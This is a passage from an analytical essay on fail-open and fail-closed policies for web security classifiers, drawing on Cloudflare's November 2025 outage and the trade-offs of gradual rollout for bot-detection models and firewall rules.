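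The base rate p can also rise during a failure, because attackers who learn that a classifier has stopped working have a reason to send more attacks. An operator who uses the base rate from a normal day would then underestimate the risk of failing open.

### What an attacker could gain from a failure

The November outage provides some evidence about what happens when a large filter stops working. Some customers bypassed Cloudflare by changing their DNS records so that visitors connected directly to their servers. ThousandEyes observed the first of these changes at around 11:48. The social network X switched at about 13:40 and returned the next day. In the meantime, its connection delay from Tokyo rose from 1.2 to 112 milliseconds because visitors no longer connected to a nearby Cloudflare data centre.

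These sites also lost Cloudflare's firewall and other protections. Aaron Turner, a security expert quoted by Krebs on Security (2025), said several prominent sites had bypassed Cloudflare for about eight hours. He thought criminal groups had probably noticed the DNS changes and tried new attacks. One company he worked with had a huge increase in log entries and was still trying to determine how many were malicious. The risk he described is plausible, but the article doesn't document any successful break-in.

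Failing closed was therefore less safe than it looked. If the bot detector alone had failed open, the firewall would have kept inspecting requests. Because the whole proxy failed, some customers chose to bypass it, which left them without the bot detector or the firewall. Customers who couldn't bypass it, for example because they were locked out of Cloudflare's dashboard, stayed behind the proxy, and their sites were down.

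To repeat the November failure, an attacker would have had to get more than 200 features into a file that Cloudflare generated internally. Ordinary web requests couldn't have done that, since duplicate database rows had made the file grow. Cloudflare now intends to check its own configuration files as strictly as data from users.

Newer systems may give attackers more influence. Cloudflare launched a continuously retrained bot model on 31 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Cloudflare launches Adaptive Intelligence to rewrite bot rules on the fly* (2026). It plans to supplement the model with short-lived detection rules generated automatically from recent attacks. An attacker might try to send traffic that leads to a slow or inaccurate rule. This risk is speculative, and the tests Cloudflare runs before it uses a rule should catch many such problems.

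A system that fails open under heavy load, letting requests through unchecked, gives attackers a reason to overload it. They could flood the classifier with requests that take a lot of computation and send the real attack while it isn't checking, as Smith and colleagues did with Snort. To prevent this, an operator can keep spare capacity, limit the work for each request and prioritize the classifier's simplest checks when time runs short.

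Failures that affect only one request need a different policy. If a firewall forwards requests that take too long to check, an attacker only has to add something slow to the attack. Blocking such a request affects only its sender, so failing closed usually makes sense here, even for a service that fails open when the whole classifier stops. Vercel, for example, changed its firewall to block requests it couldn't parse.

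### What gradual rollout costs

Cloudflare's other main change was to release most configuration updates gradually, as it already did with software. A new component called Snapstone sends an update to part of the network, monitors the effects and reverses the update automatically if something goes wrong. Cloudflare also runs separate copies of some services for different groups of customers, and updates reach free customers first. Before the outage, the file that defined the bot models' features did not go through a gradual release, although new models did, according to *Monitoring machine learning models for bot detection*, another Cloudflare account.

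A staged rollout should catch a crash very quickly. If the first stage covered 0.1% of Cloudflare's traffic, it would include about 81,000 requests a second at the network's 2025 average, and a sudden rise in error pages would be obvious within seconds. A loss of accuracy is much harder to notice. If the false positive rate doubled from 0.001% to 0.002%, the first stage would block less than one more harmless request a second, and nothing would label the block as a mistake.

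To look for such errors, Cloudflare runs each new version of its bot model in the background on live traffic and compares it with the current one. It also monitors how many visitors pass the challenges meant to stop bots, because a high number may mean the model is flagging real people. Running two models takes extra processor time, and a check can bring down a service even when its results don't block anyone, as happened in the 2019 outage.

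A gradual release also delays protection. Before the change, a new feature file could reach the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare doesn't say how long the release takes now. If it took an hour and a new file still appeared every five minutes, then by Little's law 12 files would be in release at once. The system would have to track which servers had which version, or Cloudflare would have to produce files less often. Servers in the last stage would also use features up to an hour older than the ones used by servers in the first stage.

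An hour's delay would matter little against most new bots. Cloudflare says that attackers change their tools over days, while its earlier models went months between updates. Gradually releasing a continuously retrained model would still be far faster than updating it every few months. Attackers could presumably study new detections on the sites that receive them first, but only until the release is complete.

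Firewall rules for newly published flaws are more urgent. A working React2Shell exploit appeared about 30 hours after disclosure, so a one-hour gradual release would have used only a small part of the available time. But when attackers are already exploiting a flaw, every site in the later stages stays exposed for that hour. If those sites received 10 attacks a minute, a one-hour delay would let up to 600 through. An immediate release would stop those attacks but could cause another outage.

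Cloudflare considers instant updates useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". Its policy covers most configuration changes, and in 2019 the company kept an exception for active attacks. Such an exception is hard to avoid, but engineers will tend to use it when they have the least time to check a change, as they did with the instant system on 5 December 2025.
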